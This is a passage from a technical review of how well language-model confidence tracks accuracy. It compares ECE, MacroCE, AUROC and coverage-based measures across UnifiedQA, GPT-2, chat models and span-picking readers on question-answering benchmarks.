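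The estimate may be somewhat high. For fine-tuned BART, doubling the ECE gives a gap of 33 points. With an accuracy of 66%, the model's average confidence would have to be over 99%, which is possible but extreme.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 large raised its accuracy by 14 points but barely changed its ECE, which went from 24.4 to 24.3. The conversion helps explain why, since the implied average confidence also rose by about 14 points, from about 76% to about 90%.

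The two methods' results differ more when there are more options. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) gives an ECE of 29.3 points for the open model Granite-3.3-8B on tasks with 20 options. Pooling all 20 candidates could not have produced an ECE above 10 points, so the figure must refer to the chosen answers. The same gap between confidence and accuracy would give an ECE of about 2.9 points by Jiang and colleagues' method.

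### Missing answers in the extractive questions

The conversion does not work for extractive questions, because the right span may not be among the five candidates. The five confidences still add up to one, so they average 20%. If the right answer were missing for 30% of the questions, only 14% of candidates would be right. The pooled ECE would then be at least 6 points, even if the confidences were correct relative to each other.

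UnifiedQA's extractive ECE of 11.4 points may therefore depend heavily on how Jiang and colleagues built the list of candidate answers. They found 40.1% accuracy on the test sets, which were SQuAD 2, Quoref and ROPES. Khashabi and colleagues measured an average score of 65.5 on the same datasets when UnifiedQA 3B wrote its own answers. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because Khashabi and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping words. But SQuAD 2 also includes questions that the passage does not answer, for which no span is right, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they handled them.

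They had a different explanation for the poor extractive results. They measured entropy, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. It averaged 0.40 for the extractive questions and 0.13 for the multiple-choice ones, and they argue that this difference partly explains why the spans were harder to calibrate. The candidates could also be near-duplicates, such as "public official" and "public officials" for one question.

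### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The 9.5-point average is mostly an in-domain result, because UnifiedQA had already been trained on RACE, ARC and MCTest, which are all among the main tests. Khashabi and colleagues also trained it on SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2, NarrativeQA, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. SIQA and AI2's science questions are not among the training datasets, although the science questions resemble ARC's.

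MMLU is out-of-domain for UnifiedQA. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, tested UnifiedQA on it without further fine-tuning. In *UnifiedQA-v2*, Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022) also list it among the datasets the original model had not seen.

Jiang and colleagues do describe the main tests as out-of-domain, but only relative to seven other multiple-choice datasets they used to repair the model's calibration. UnifiedQA had trained on just two of those seven, OpenBookQA and the easier half of ARC. It was somewhat worse calibrated on this less familiar data, with an ECE of 13.3 points, compared with 9.5 on the main tests. Adjusting for the number of options per question, which ranges from two to eight in the seven datasets, still leaves an estimated gap of about 22 points, compared with 18 on the main tests.

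*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared BERT, RoBERTa and three similar classifiers, and all five were also worse calibrated out-of-domain. Calibration error increased most in XLNet, which was pretrained to predict a text's tokens one at a time in shuffled order. The paper suggests that this kind of pretraining may be vulnerable to a change of domain. XLNet's pretraining is closer to a generator's than BERT's is, so the suggestion is relevant to generative models, but it is based on a single model.

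UnifiedQA's ECE of 9.5 points is well above the in-domain ECE of BERT and RoBERTa, which was below 3 points. This is the fairer comparison because UnifiedQA's tests were mostly familiar. Its ECE is within their out-of-domain range of 3.6 to 12.6, but its estimated gap on the chosen answer is about 19 points.

The closest out-of-domain comparison is between MMLU and HellaSWAG, which both have four options. UnifiedQA was right on 44% of MMLU, while BERT and RoBERTa were right on 34% and 42% of HellaSWAG. The classifiers' ECE on HellaSWAG was about 12 to 13 points, compared with an estimated 44 for UnifiedQA on MMLU. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 41 points between its in-domain test and HellaSWAG, and its average confidence fell by at least 27. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell by 33 points between the main tests and MMLU, but its implied confidence fell by only about 8, from 96% to 88%.

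Putting the two studies on the same scale therefore makes UnifiedQA look worse. The difference is too large to be explained by imprecision in the conversion. It is unclear whether generation contributes to it, because the studies also used different questions, networks and training data.

Fine-tuning may partly explain the poor calibration. Khashabi and colleagues drew equally often from each of the eight datasets, regardless of size. They trained the 11-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps on eight examples at a time, or about 100,000 examples per dataset. MCTest has only 1,400 training questions, so the model was trained on each of them about 70 times. This repetition could produce the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues saw in networks that already got nearly all their training examples right. For BART, the recipe used 120 examples at a time. If Jiang and colleagues kept that number,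 their BART was trained on each MCTest question more than 1,000 times. A classifier trained this way might also become overconfident.

### What the repairs achieved

Jiang and colleagues then tried to improve the calibration of UnifiedQA 3B, beginning with its training. They fine-tuned it for 3,000 more steps on the seven repair datasets, using a loss that compares the candidates with each other. One version, softmax fine-tuning, uses the cross-entropy of the candidate-normalised probability:

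L = −log [ P(a | q) / Σ P(c | q) ]

Here a is the right answer, and the sum covers all candidates c. Like a classifier's loss, it trains the confidence directly.

The other version, margin fine-tuning, uses the logarithm of the string probability, written s, and a fixed margin τ:

L = Σ max(0, τ + s(c) − s(a)), summed over the wrong candidates

The margin loss is zero once the right answer scores at least τ higher than every wrong one, so training then stops pushing the confidence up. If τ were 2 and there were four options, the loss could be zero at a confidence of 71%. The softmax loss keeps falling as the confidence approaches 100%, which may be why the margin loss worked a little better.

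The researchers took the model with margin fine-tuning and tried four further changes:

- **Temperature scaling.** They used the logarithms of the string probabilities as the scores and fitted the temperature on held-out questions from the repair datasets.
- **Decision trees.** They trained a program that applies a series of simple rules to predict whether a candidate is right. It uses the candidate's confidence, the spread of confidence over the list, how predictable the question's text is to the model, and the lengths of the question and answer.
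- **Paraphrases.** They translated each option into German and back to get other wordings, then added up the string probabilities of five of them.
- **Retrieved text.** They added the opening sentences of a relevant Wikipedia article to the question.

| Method | Accuracy, main tests | ECE, main tests | Accuracy, MMLU | ECE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA 3B, unrepaired | 76.9% | 9.5 | 43.7% | 22.2 |
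| Softmax fine-tuning | 76.7% | 6.5 | 43.3% | 16.1 |
| Margin fine-tuning | 76.9% | 5.7 | 43.1% | 14.4 |
| Margin and temperature | 76.9% | 4.9 | 43.1% | 7.5 |
| Margin and decision trees | 77.1% | 5.5 | 43.1% | 8.8 |
| Margin and paraphrases | 76.7% | 5.1 | 42.9% | 12.2 |
| Margin and retrieved text | 74.4% | 5.1 | 43.2% | 13.0 |
| Margin, temperature, paraphrases and retrieved text | 74.8% | 4.4 | 43.1% | 7.9 |

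The combination in the last row more than halved the ECE on the main tests, from 9.5 to 4.4 points. By the same rough conversion as before, confidence in the chosen answers would still have been off by about 9 points. The combination also lowered accuracy by two points, apparently because of the retrieved text. On MMLU, it did slightly worse than margin fine-tuning with temperature scaling alone.

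The fitted temperature was too high for the main tests. In the combined method it was 1.35, but 1.13 would have been best for the test questions, so the model became underconfident in its high-confidence answers. At 1.13, the reliability diagram was almost exactly on the diagonal, but a developer would need labelled questions of the new kind to find that value.

Paraphrasing worked better with more wordings, up to about ten, and mainly helped with short questions. None of the methods helped much with extractive questions; the best, decision trees, reduced the ECE from 11.4 points to 10.3. One would expect this if many of the candidate lists lacked the right answer, since neither temperature scaling nor paraphrasing can add it.

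The same fixes also improved the calibration of the other generative models. Margin fine-tuning and temperature scaling together reduced GPT-2 large's ECE from 24.3 points to 6.7 and raised its accuracy from 41.4% to 45.0%. BART's ECE fell from 16.6 points to 6.4, but its accuracy also fell by three points. For UnifiedQA 11B, margin fine-tuning alone cut the ECE from 6.7 points to 3.4, and adding temperature scaling raised it slightly. Poor calibration over a list of options is therefore not inherent to generative models.

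The improvement from extra fine-tuning does not establish that the token-by-token loss caused the poor calibration. The fine-tuning kept the same network and scoring, but it changed the data as well as the loss. It used a loss that compares candidates, and five of its seven datasets were new to UnifiedQA. Jiang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same questions with the token-by-token loss, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 9.5 to 5.7 points came from the new loss and how much from the new questions.

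Temperature scaling gives clearer evidence about why the models were poorly calibrated, because it adds no knowledge and never changes which option a model prefers. On MMLU, it cut the ECE remaining after margin fine-tuning from 14.4 points to 7.5, so about half of that remaining error came from confidences that were too extreme.

Newer models can have the same problem. The *AnyJev Technical Report* lists six open models, including Qwen3-32B and Phi-4-mini, with ECEs of 18.5 to 29.3 points on the 20-option tasks. The ECEs fell to between 5.2 and 9.8 points after averaging each model's probabilities over different orders of the options, correcting for its preference for certain labels and fitting a temperature.

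## What accuracy on the most confident questions shows

Radford and colleagues had GPT-2 write its own answers to questions, with no options to choose from, and reported its accuracy on the questions where it was most confident. Jiang and colleagues instead measured the ECE of a smaller GPT-2. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### GPT-2's answers to search queries

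The questions came from *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of real Google queries of at least eight words, each paired with a Wikipedia page on which annotators looked for the answer. GPT-2 did not get the page, and Radford and colleagues had kept Wikipedia out of its training text, so it had to use what it had learned from other websites. The prompt began with example questions and answers to show the model that answers should be short. An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer exactly.

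The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 4.1% of the questions right, 5.3 times as many as the smallest version. The smallest did no better than a program that gives the most common answer to each type of question, which got 1.0% right. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, got 14 out of 100 right in the same setting.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes GPT-2's answer probabilities as "well calibrated" and reports 63.1% accuracy on the 1% of questions where the model was most confident. Its question-answering section supplies only this figure and a list of the 30 most confident answers with their probabilities, without ECE or a reliability diagram.

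Natural Questions has 7,830 development questions, so the 1% that GPT-2 was most confident about amounts to about 78 questions. GPT-2 got about 49 of these right, which is about 15% of its roughly 321 right answers. It got about 272 of the other 7,752 questions right, or 3.5%.

With only 78 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points, so GPT-2's accuracy on a much larger set of such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 74%. But GPT-2 would get only about three of 78 randomly chosen questions right, and it got 49 of these right, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. It was about 15 times as accurate on its most confident questions as it was overall.

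The number 78 is slightly uncertain, because no whole number of right answers out of 78 gives 63.1% (49 gives 62.8% and 50 gives 64.1%). Radford's group may have scored a somewhat different set. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that annotators found a short or yes-or-no answer for only 36% of the examples, and Radford's group does not explain in the GPT-2 paper how it treated the rest. If it had dropped them, the top 1% would be about 28 questions, but 21 of the first 28 answers in the published list are right, which is 75% rather than 63.1%.

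### Coverage and accuracy at a coverage

Accuracy on the most confident answers is a natural measure for a system that may decline to answer. The share of questions it does answer is its coverage. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, defines coverage and accuracy in terms of a confidence threshold t:

c(t) = share of questions with a confidence of at least t

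a(t) = accuracy on those questions

Accuracy at 10% coverage is a(t) at the threshold that keeps 10% of the questions. GPT-2's 63.1% is its accuracy at 1% coverage. *LitCab* (2023), a study of how to calibrate language models, also uses the reverse measure, the largest share of questions a model can answer while its accuracy stays above a chosen level.

Lowering the confidence threshold step by step traces a curve from the single most confident answer to the whole test. For GPT-2, the published list gives a few early points, and the two accuracy figures give the later ones.

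| Most confident answers kept | Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14% | 10 | 91% |
| 21 | 0.27% | 14 | 67% |
| 30 | 0.38% | 22 | 73% |
| about 78 | 1% | about 49 | 63% |
| 7,830 | 100% | about 321 | 4% |

Accuracy mostly falls as coverage grows, but it rises between 21 and 30 answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* notes that a higher threshold often gives higher accuracy, but does not always do so. The rise may be due to chance, since there are so few answers.

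Accuracy at a single coverage level leaves most of the curve unknown. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) plots the error rate instead of the accuracy, which gives the risk-coverage curve, and summarises performance across all thresholds by the area under it. The choice of coverage level also limits the highest possible accuracy. At 10% coverage, which includes 783 questions, GPT-2's accuracy could not have exceeded 41%, because it had only 321 right answers in total.

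### Ranking ability and calibration are separate

Selecting the top 1% uses only the order of the confidences. GPT-2 was most confident, at 83.4%, when it answered "Charles Darwin" to a question about who wrote *On the Origin of Species*. Halving all of GPT-2's confidences would lower this one to 41.7%, but it would still be the highest. The same 78 questions would make up the top 1%, so accuracy at 1% coverage would remain 63.1%. Calibration would change a great deal, because the average confidence of the 30 listed answers would fall from 58.9% to 29.5%, while the same 22 would be right.

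A model that also got 4.1% of the questions right and gave every answer a confidence of 4.1% would be perfectly calibrated. But since all its answers would have the same confidence, no 1% of them would be the most confident.

Accuracy at a given coverage therefore measures ranking ability. According to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, the performance of any system that uses a confidence threshold to decide what to answer likewise depends on how well the confidence ranks inputs by their chance of being answered correctly.

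Researchers do not always separate ranking from calibration. *LitCab* includes accuracy at a given coverage among its measures of calibration, alongside ECE. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses accuracy at 80% coverage to compare rankings and ECE to measure calibration. GPT-2's 63.1% does not support calling the model calibrated under the usual definition, which requires confidence to match accuracy. It supports only the weaker claim that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy.

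Accuracy on the most confident questions also depends on overall accuracy. A model that got 80% of the questions right and assigned its confidences at random would have about 80% accuracy at 1% coverage, which is higher than GPT-2's accuracy at that coverage, even though its confidences would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

Unlike halving, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the more confident answer. Suppose the options of one question have raw scores of 3, 0 and 0, and those of another have 2, 0 and −10. At a temperature of 1, the top options get 91% and 88%. At a temperature of 2, they get 69% and 73%. The order reverses because the first question has two rival options that gain probability when the temperature rises, while the second effectively has one. Repairing a model's calibration this way can therefore raise or lower its accuracy at a given coverage.

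### What GPT-2's published confidences add

If a model is calibrated, its accuracy above a threshold equals its average confidence above that threshold:

a(t) = average confidence of all answers with a confidence of at least t

If accuracy equals confidence at every level of confidence, the two averages above the threshold must be equal as well.

GPT-2 was right on 63.1% of the 1% of questions it was most confident about. Comparing that accuracy with its average confidence on the same questions would partly test its calibration. An average near 63% would put this group on the diagonal of a reliability diagram, while an average of 90% would mean the model was overconfident by 27 points. Radford and colleagues did not report the average, but they listed the probabilities of the 30 most confident answers, so we can calculate it for those.

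Of those 30 answers, 22 were right (73.3%). GPT-2's average confidence in them was 58.9%, so it was underconfident by about 14 points. The pattern is less regular when the answers are divided into three groups.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 11 | 73.4% | 10 | 90.9% | +17.5 points |
| 50–60% | 10 | 54.1% | 4 | 40.0% | −14.1 points |
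| Below 50% | 9 | 46.7% | 8 | 88.9% | +42.2 points |

Two of the errors in the middle group are answers of the wrong kind. GPT-2 answered "Janet Yellen" when asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, a post she had held, and "Montana" when asked which state forms the western boundary of Montana. It gave both answers a probability of about 52%, presumably because the words are closely associated with the questions.

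Thirty answers are too few to establish that GPT-2 was underconfident. If all 30 probabilities were exactly right, the expected number of correct answers would be 17.7, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The actual 22 is about 1.7 standard deviations higher, and a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 22 correct about 7% of the time. The ECE calculated from the three groups is even less reliable. It is about 24 points, but a perfectly calibrated model would average about 12 points on groups this small.

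The 63.1% accuracy makes underconfidence more likely. The list is in order of confidence and ends at 45.2%, so if the top 1% is 78 questions, GPT-2's confidence was 45.2% or less on each of the 48 that aren't listed. It must have answered about 27 of those correctly, or 56%. Its average confidence across the top 1% would then be at most 50.5%, which is at least 12 points below its accuracy. That gap is about 2.2 standard deviations or more, which would be fairly good evidence that GPT-2 was underconfident on these questions. One possible reason is that some of the probability of a right answer went to other wordings of it.

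The most confident 1% of answers would hardly affect an ECE for the whole test. A 12-point gap between confidence and accuracy in that group adds only about 0.12 points to the total. The ECE depends almost entirely on the other 99% of the questions, where GPT-2's accuracy was about 3.5% and its confidences were all between zero and 45.2%.

If the confidences of those answers closely matched their accuracy, GPT-2 would be almost perfectly calibrated. If the confidences averaged 20%, its ECE would be at least 16 points. If nearly all of the confidences were just under 45.2%, its ECE would be about 41 points. The published figures are compatible with all three cases.

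### A low ECE can come from a useless confidence

*Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) used real data to test a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, and it had a lower ECE than any of the methods it was compared with. The question-answering system in the experiment finds Wikipedia passages that may answer a question and uses a BERT-based network to pick a phrase from them. It does not write its own answers, so the experiment tests ECE as a measure rather than the calibration of generators.

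For the baseline, they gave every answer a confidence equal to the system's accuracy on development questions. They compared it with temperature scaling and several other methods, including their own, ConsCal, which compares the answers from five copies of the network saved at different points in training. If enough copies gave the same answer, the confidence is 100%, and otherwise it is zero.

The table shows results for questions from Natural Questions. The last column gives MacroCE, which the researchers proposed as an alternative to ECE. Lower values are better for both.

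| Method | Accuracy | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 35.2% | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 35.2% | 4.7 | 42.5 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 35.2% | 2.0 | 50.0 |
| ConsCal | 35.2% | 33.1 | 31.7 |

The constant confidence had an ECE of only 2.0 points, although it is the same for right and wrong answers. It also had the lowest ECE on out-of-domain questions from HotpotQA, at 11.3 points. Temperature scaling had a similar but less extreme effect there. The system's accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.5%, and temperature scaling moved all the confidences to between 10% and 50%, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

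MacroCE rewards high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and gives the two equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − confidence) over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers]

Giving every answer the same confidence always results in a MacroCE of 50 points, because raising that confidence reduces the error on right answers by as much as it increases the error on wrong ones. ConsCal had the best MacroCE, although its ECE was slightly worse than that of the original confidences.

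Si and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge whether the system's answers to 100 questions were right. Five people saw no confidences, five saw the original ones, five saw temperature-scaled ones and five saw ConsCal ones. The researchers scored the judgements with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that people accepted. F1 was 0.46 without confidences, 0.48 with the original ones, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with ConsCal. Temperature scaling helped people even though it hardly changed MacroCE. ConsCal's advantage over temperature scaling is small for groups of five people, but it counts against using ECE alone, since ConsCal had a much higher ECE.

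MacroCE depends on the confidence values themselves as well as on how well they rank answers. Suppose a model gives all its right answers a confidence of 90% and all its wrong ones 80%. It ranks them perfectly, so a threshold of 85% would remove every error. But its MacroCE is 45 points, the average of 10 and 80, which is barely better than the 50 points a constant confidence would score. The measure also favours confidences near zero or 100%, even when a question is uncertain. Si's group acknowledges that some applications need a middling confidence to express uncertainty.

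### Chat models that rank well but are overconfident

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) used the example with 90% and 80% in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* to explain how a chat model's probabilities could be inaccurate and still indicate which answers to trust. They asked models multiple-choice questions from five datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, and measured a model's confidence as the probability of the option letter it wrote.

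Plaut and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The March 2025 version covers 15 models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o, and most of them were clearly overconfident. They typically gave confidences above 95% even in groups of answers where only 60% were right. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.07, so more accurate models were not noticeably better calibrated. With only 15 models, though, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

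The researchers measured ranking ability with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% if the confidences are random and 100% if every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. Unlike accuracy at a coverage, the AUROC does not rise just because a model gets more questions right. Halving all the confidences also leaves it unchanged.

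An earlier version of the paper, from October 2024, tested a slightly different set of 14 models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across the 14 models, AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83. Plaut and colleagues expect ranking ability, but not calibration, to keep improving as models become more capable. Accuracy alone does not determine ranking ability. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 16 points. Ranking ability also depends on the questions. On WinoGrande, where a model has to work out who or what a sentence refers to, the average AUROC was only 57.9%, although the models were about as accurate there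 as on the other datasets.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" gives too little information to calculate an AUROC for GPT-2. If GPT-2's confidence ranked answers randomly outside the top 1%, the AUROC would be about 57%. If all its other right answers came immediately after the top 1%, the AUROC would be over 99%. So its 63.1% accuracy on the 1% of questions it was most confident about is strong evidence that it could rank answers at the very top, but it may have had little ability to rank the other 99%.

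Plaut and colleagues then tested whether the models could score better by declining to answer some questions. A right answer earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong answer cost c points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − c × (1 − p),

which is above zero when p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 2 points, a model should therefore answer only when it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

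A calibrated model could use two-thirds as its confidence threshold straight away. An overconfident model would give too many wrong answers at that threshold, so the researchers chose the threshold that scored best on 20 questions with known answers. With the 2-point penalty, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5 and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. Good ranking was enough for these gains. Good calibration would have removed the need for the 20 labelled questions, and for a new set when the kind of question changed.

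These models are now old, and all the questions were multiple-choice. The researchers could not test the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini because OpenAI's interface did not provide their probabilities. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied newer open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, including their answers to mathematics and programming problems. They compared the string probability of each complete response, which could be up to 3,072 tokens long, with whether the response was correct.

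Within a single dataset, responses with a higher string probability were usually more likely to be right. This relationship was strongest on MATH500, a set of math problems, and tended to be stronger where the models were more accurate. It was mostly positive for post-trained models. It varied more for base models, and was often strongly negative for them on a test of following instructions. GPT-2's success in the top 1% is unexpected given these results, because it was a base model with very low accuracy. However, its answers were only a few words long, while the newer models' responses often contained whole solutions.

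Zenn and Geiping found no consistent relationship between string probability and correctness among several responses to the same question. String probability is therefore more useful for deciding which questions to let a model answer than for choosing among its answers to one question. Their correlations, like GPT-2's accuracy on the 1% of questions where it was most confident, measure ranking, so a model with the same results could still be severely overconfident or underconfident.

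### The two GPT-2 reports side by side

OpenAI's favourable report and Jiang and colleagues' unfavourable one differ in almost every part of the test.

| | OpenAI's test, 2019 | Jiang and colleagues' test, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.7 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning on question answering | none | tested both without and with it |
| Questions | search queries | mostly school science, reading comprehension and social situations |
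| Answer format | written by the model | chosen from listed options |
| Score | probability of the written answer | candidate-normalised probability |
| Measure | accuracy at a coverage of 1% | ECE over all candidates |
| Result | 63.1%, compared with 4.1% overall | 24.4 points without fine-tuning, 24.3 with it |

Both results can be true, because a model can be most confident in the answers that are most likely to be correct and still give confidences that are far from its accuracy. The difference in model size may have contributed, but it is not needed to explain the results.

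The scores also contain different information. When GPT-2 has learned little about the subject of a question, its probability may be spread over so many strings that the answer it generates has a probability of only 2%. Such a low probability puts the question far down the ranking, so the top 1% contains mostly questions that GPT-2 can answer.

Candidate normalisation discards the total probability that GPT-2 assigned to the options. Suppose the string probabilities of four options are 20%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The first option then has a candidate-normalised probability of 87%. It would still have 87% if the string probabilities were a thousand times lower, at 0.02%, 0.001%, 0.001% and 0.001%.

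This could make the same GPT-2 look good in one test and bad in the other, but neither group checked. A direct test would run one version of GPT-2 on one set of questions, calculate both the probability of its written answer and the candidate-normalised probability, and report the ECE and the AUROC for each.

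## Answer-writing and span-picking models compared on the same questions

The tests of BERT, UnifiedQA and GPT-2 used different questions as well as different models, so they can't show whether writing an answer makes a model's confidence less reliable. A fairer comparison gives a generator and a classifier-style model the same questions and marks their answers by the same rule. Two studies made this comparison with Natural Questions, the search queries that Radford and colleagues had used for GPT-2. In both, the classifier-style model was a span-picking reader, which copies its answer from a retrieved text.

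### How a span-picking reader chooses an answer

Both studies used a system called dense passage retrieval (DPR). One part of the system turns the question and every Wikipedia passage into vectors and retrieves the passages whose vectors best match the question's. The reader, a BERT network, then processes the question together with each passage. It gives the passage a score for how likely it is to contain the answer, and gives each token one score as the possible start of the answer and another as the possible end. The total for a span is

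score(span) = passage score + start score + end score.

In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si and colleagues took the ten best spans from each of the ten best passages and applied a softmax to their 100 total scores, as a classifier does with the scores for its three or four labels. But the 100 spans may include the right answer several times, in different passages or wordings, or not at all. In training, each group of passages contained one correct passage, while at test time the retriever may find none with the answer. The softmax still divides all the probability among the 100 spans, which probably makes the reader model overconfident.

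They also tried a shorter list of the ten best spans from the highest-scoring passage. Suppose "George Eliot" has a total of 9, another span in the same passage has 6, and "Charles Dickens", in a different passage, has 8. The confidence in "George Eliot" is 71% when all three spans are included, but 95% when "Charles Dickens" is left out, because it no longer reflects any doubt about which passage to trust.

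The reader was trained on Natural Questions and also tested on three datasets outside its training data. The table shows its expected calibration error (ECE) with each list, before and after temperature scaling.

| Test questions | Accuracy, 100 spans | ECE, 100 spans | After scaling | ECE, 10 spans | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9% | 27.1 | 4.0 | 48.2 | 2.7 |
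| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 25.4 | 6.4 | 48.2 | 6.1 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9% | 41.0 | 12.5 | 59.6 | 8.4 |
| SQuAD | 12.4% | 41.7 | 12.4 | 62.7 | 13.5 |

The reader's ECE was at least 27 points before temperature scaling, even on in-domain questions, while BERT's in-domain ECE was below 3 points when it chose among a few labels. Using the shorter list of candidate answers raised the ECE on Natural Questions by 21 points, although accuracy changed by only about one point. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. Because the number of right answers on the list varies, the researchers chose the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on development questions, not the lowest cross-entropy. This favours temperature scaling somewhat, since they also used ECE to evaluate it.

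### A small T5 against a span-picking reader

In *Knowing More About Questions Can Help*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) compared DPR with T5-small, a generator with 60 million parameters. DPR searched Wikipedia, and its reader processed 100 passages per question. T5-small received only the question and generated its answer from what was stored in its parameters. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a reference answer.

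They trained a calibrator, a second program that predicts whether each answer is right, instead of reporting ECE. The simplest version used only the system's own score, which for T5 was the string probability. For DPR it was the product of the passage and span scores, either raw or normalised over the candidates. A fuller version also used the network's internal vectors for the question and, for DPR, the passage and the chosen span.

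| System | Calibrator's input | Answer accuracy | Calibrator accuracy | AUROC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | raw scores | 41.0% | 65.9% | 65.2% | 10.4% |
| DPR | normalised scores | 41.0% | 72.2% | 74.5% | 28.9% |
| DPR | normalised scores and vectors | 41.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 30.5% |
| T5-small | string probability | 25.5% | 89.3% | 86.6% | 10.4% |
| T5-small | string probability and vectors | 25.5% | 91.6% | 92.9% | 11.3% |

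Calibrators were much more accurate for T5, the generator, than for DPR, the span-picker, mainly because T5 was wrong more often. A calibrator that rejected every answer would be right 74.5% of the time for T5 and 59.0% for DPR. Using T5's string probability improved accuracy over these baselines by 14.8 points, and using DPR's normalised scores improved it by 13.2. With the vectors added, the improvements over the same baselines were 17.1 points for T5 and 18.3 for DPR.

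T5 also scored higher on AUROC, which does not have this flaw. Its lead was 12 points when the calibrator used only the scores. T5's string probability was therefore better at predicting which of its own answers were right.

DPR instead does better on coverage at 80% accuracy, but T5 had too few right answers to score well on this measure. Even if each model's confidence scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, T5 could have answered at most 32% of the questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 51% for DPR.

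The choice of 80% as the required accuracy also seems to put T5 at a disadvantage. Its better calibrator made mistakes on 8.4% of the questions, so it must have accepted right answers to at least 17.1% of them (25.5 minus 8.4). Since coverage at 80% accuracy was 11.3%, the accepted answers must have been less than 80% accurate overall. If both figures come from the same ranking, the calibrator must have accepted answers to between 28% and 34% of the questions, with an accuracy of 75 to 80%. T5's coverage at a required accuracy of 75% would then have been at least 28%, compared with 11.3% at 80%.

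Zhang and colleagues concluded that models with different accuracies are hard to compare in this way. None of the three measures compares confidence with accuracy, so the results do not show which system was better calibrated in the usual sense.

They also tested a span-picking reader, trained on SQuAD, on a mixture of SQuAD and HotpotQA. Each question came with the right passage, so retrieval could not fail. The reader's own score had an AUROC of 58.0%, not much better than chance. A calibrator using that score correctly predicted whether the reader's answers were right 58.2% of the time. A calibrator based on a separate BERT, which received the question and passage but not the reader's scores, was correct 63.5% of the time. A span-picker's confidence can therefore fail to reflect signs of difficulty in the question itself.

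### GPT-3 against a BERT reader

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) did measure ECE. It compared code-davinci-002, a GPT-3-family model now several generations old, with DPR using a 110-million-parameter BERT reader. The generator received solved examples in its prompt but no passages. The DPR system was trained on Natural Questions and scored across 100 candidate spans. The paper again used exact match to judge whether answers were correct.

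GPT-3's confidence was calculated in two ways. The first, called the language model probability, is the probability of the answer string normalised by its length. The second is the agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Test questions | System and confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BERT reader | 36.1% | 29.4 |
| | GPT-3, length-normalised | 40.5% | 18.9 |
| | GPT-3, sample agreement | 40.2% | 14.3 |
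| TriviaQA | BERT reader | 33.1% | 33.1 |
| | GPT-3, length-normalised | 73.8% | 3.8 |
| | GPT-3, sample agreement | 73.2% | 11.9 |
| HotpotQA | BERT reader | 23.6% | 45.7 |
| | GPT-3, length-normalised | 29.8% | 25.0 |
| | GPT-3, sample agreement | 28.5% | 20.7 |

The generator was better calibrated on all three datasets. The reader's ECE on TriviaQA may be a mistake, since it is identical to the reader's accuracy and a very similar reader had an ECE of 25.4 in *Re-Examining Calibration*. With either figure, GPT-3 would be much better calibrated than the reader on TriviaQA.

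The span-picking model had not been trained on TriviaQA or HotpotQA, whereas the GPT-3 results in the table come from prompts with examples from the same dataset as the questions. When the researchers used examples from Natural Questions instead, GPT-3's calibration was no worse, with an ECE of 1.6 points on TriviaQA and 24.1 on HotpotQA.

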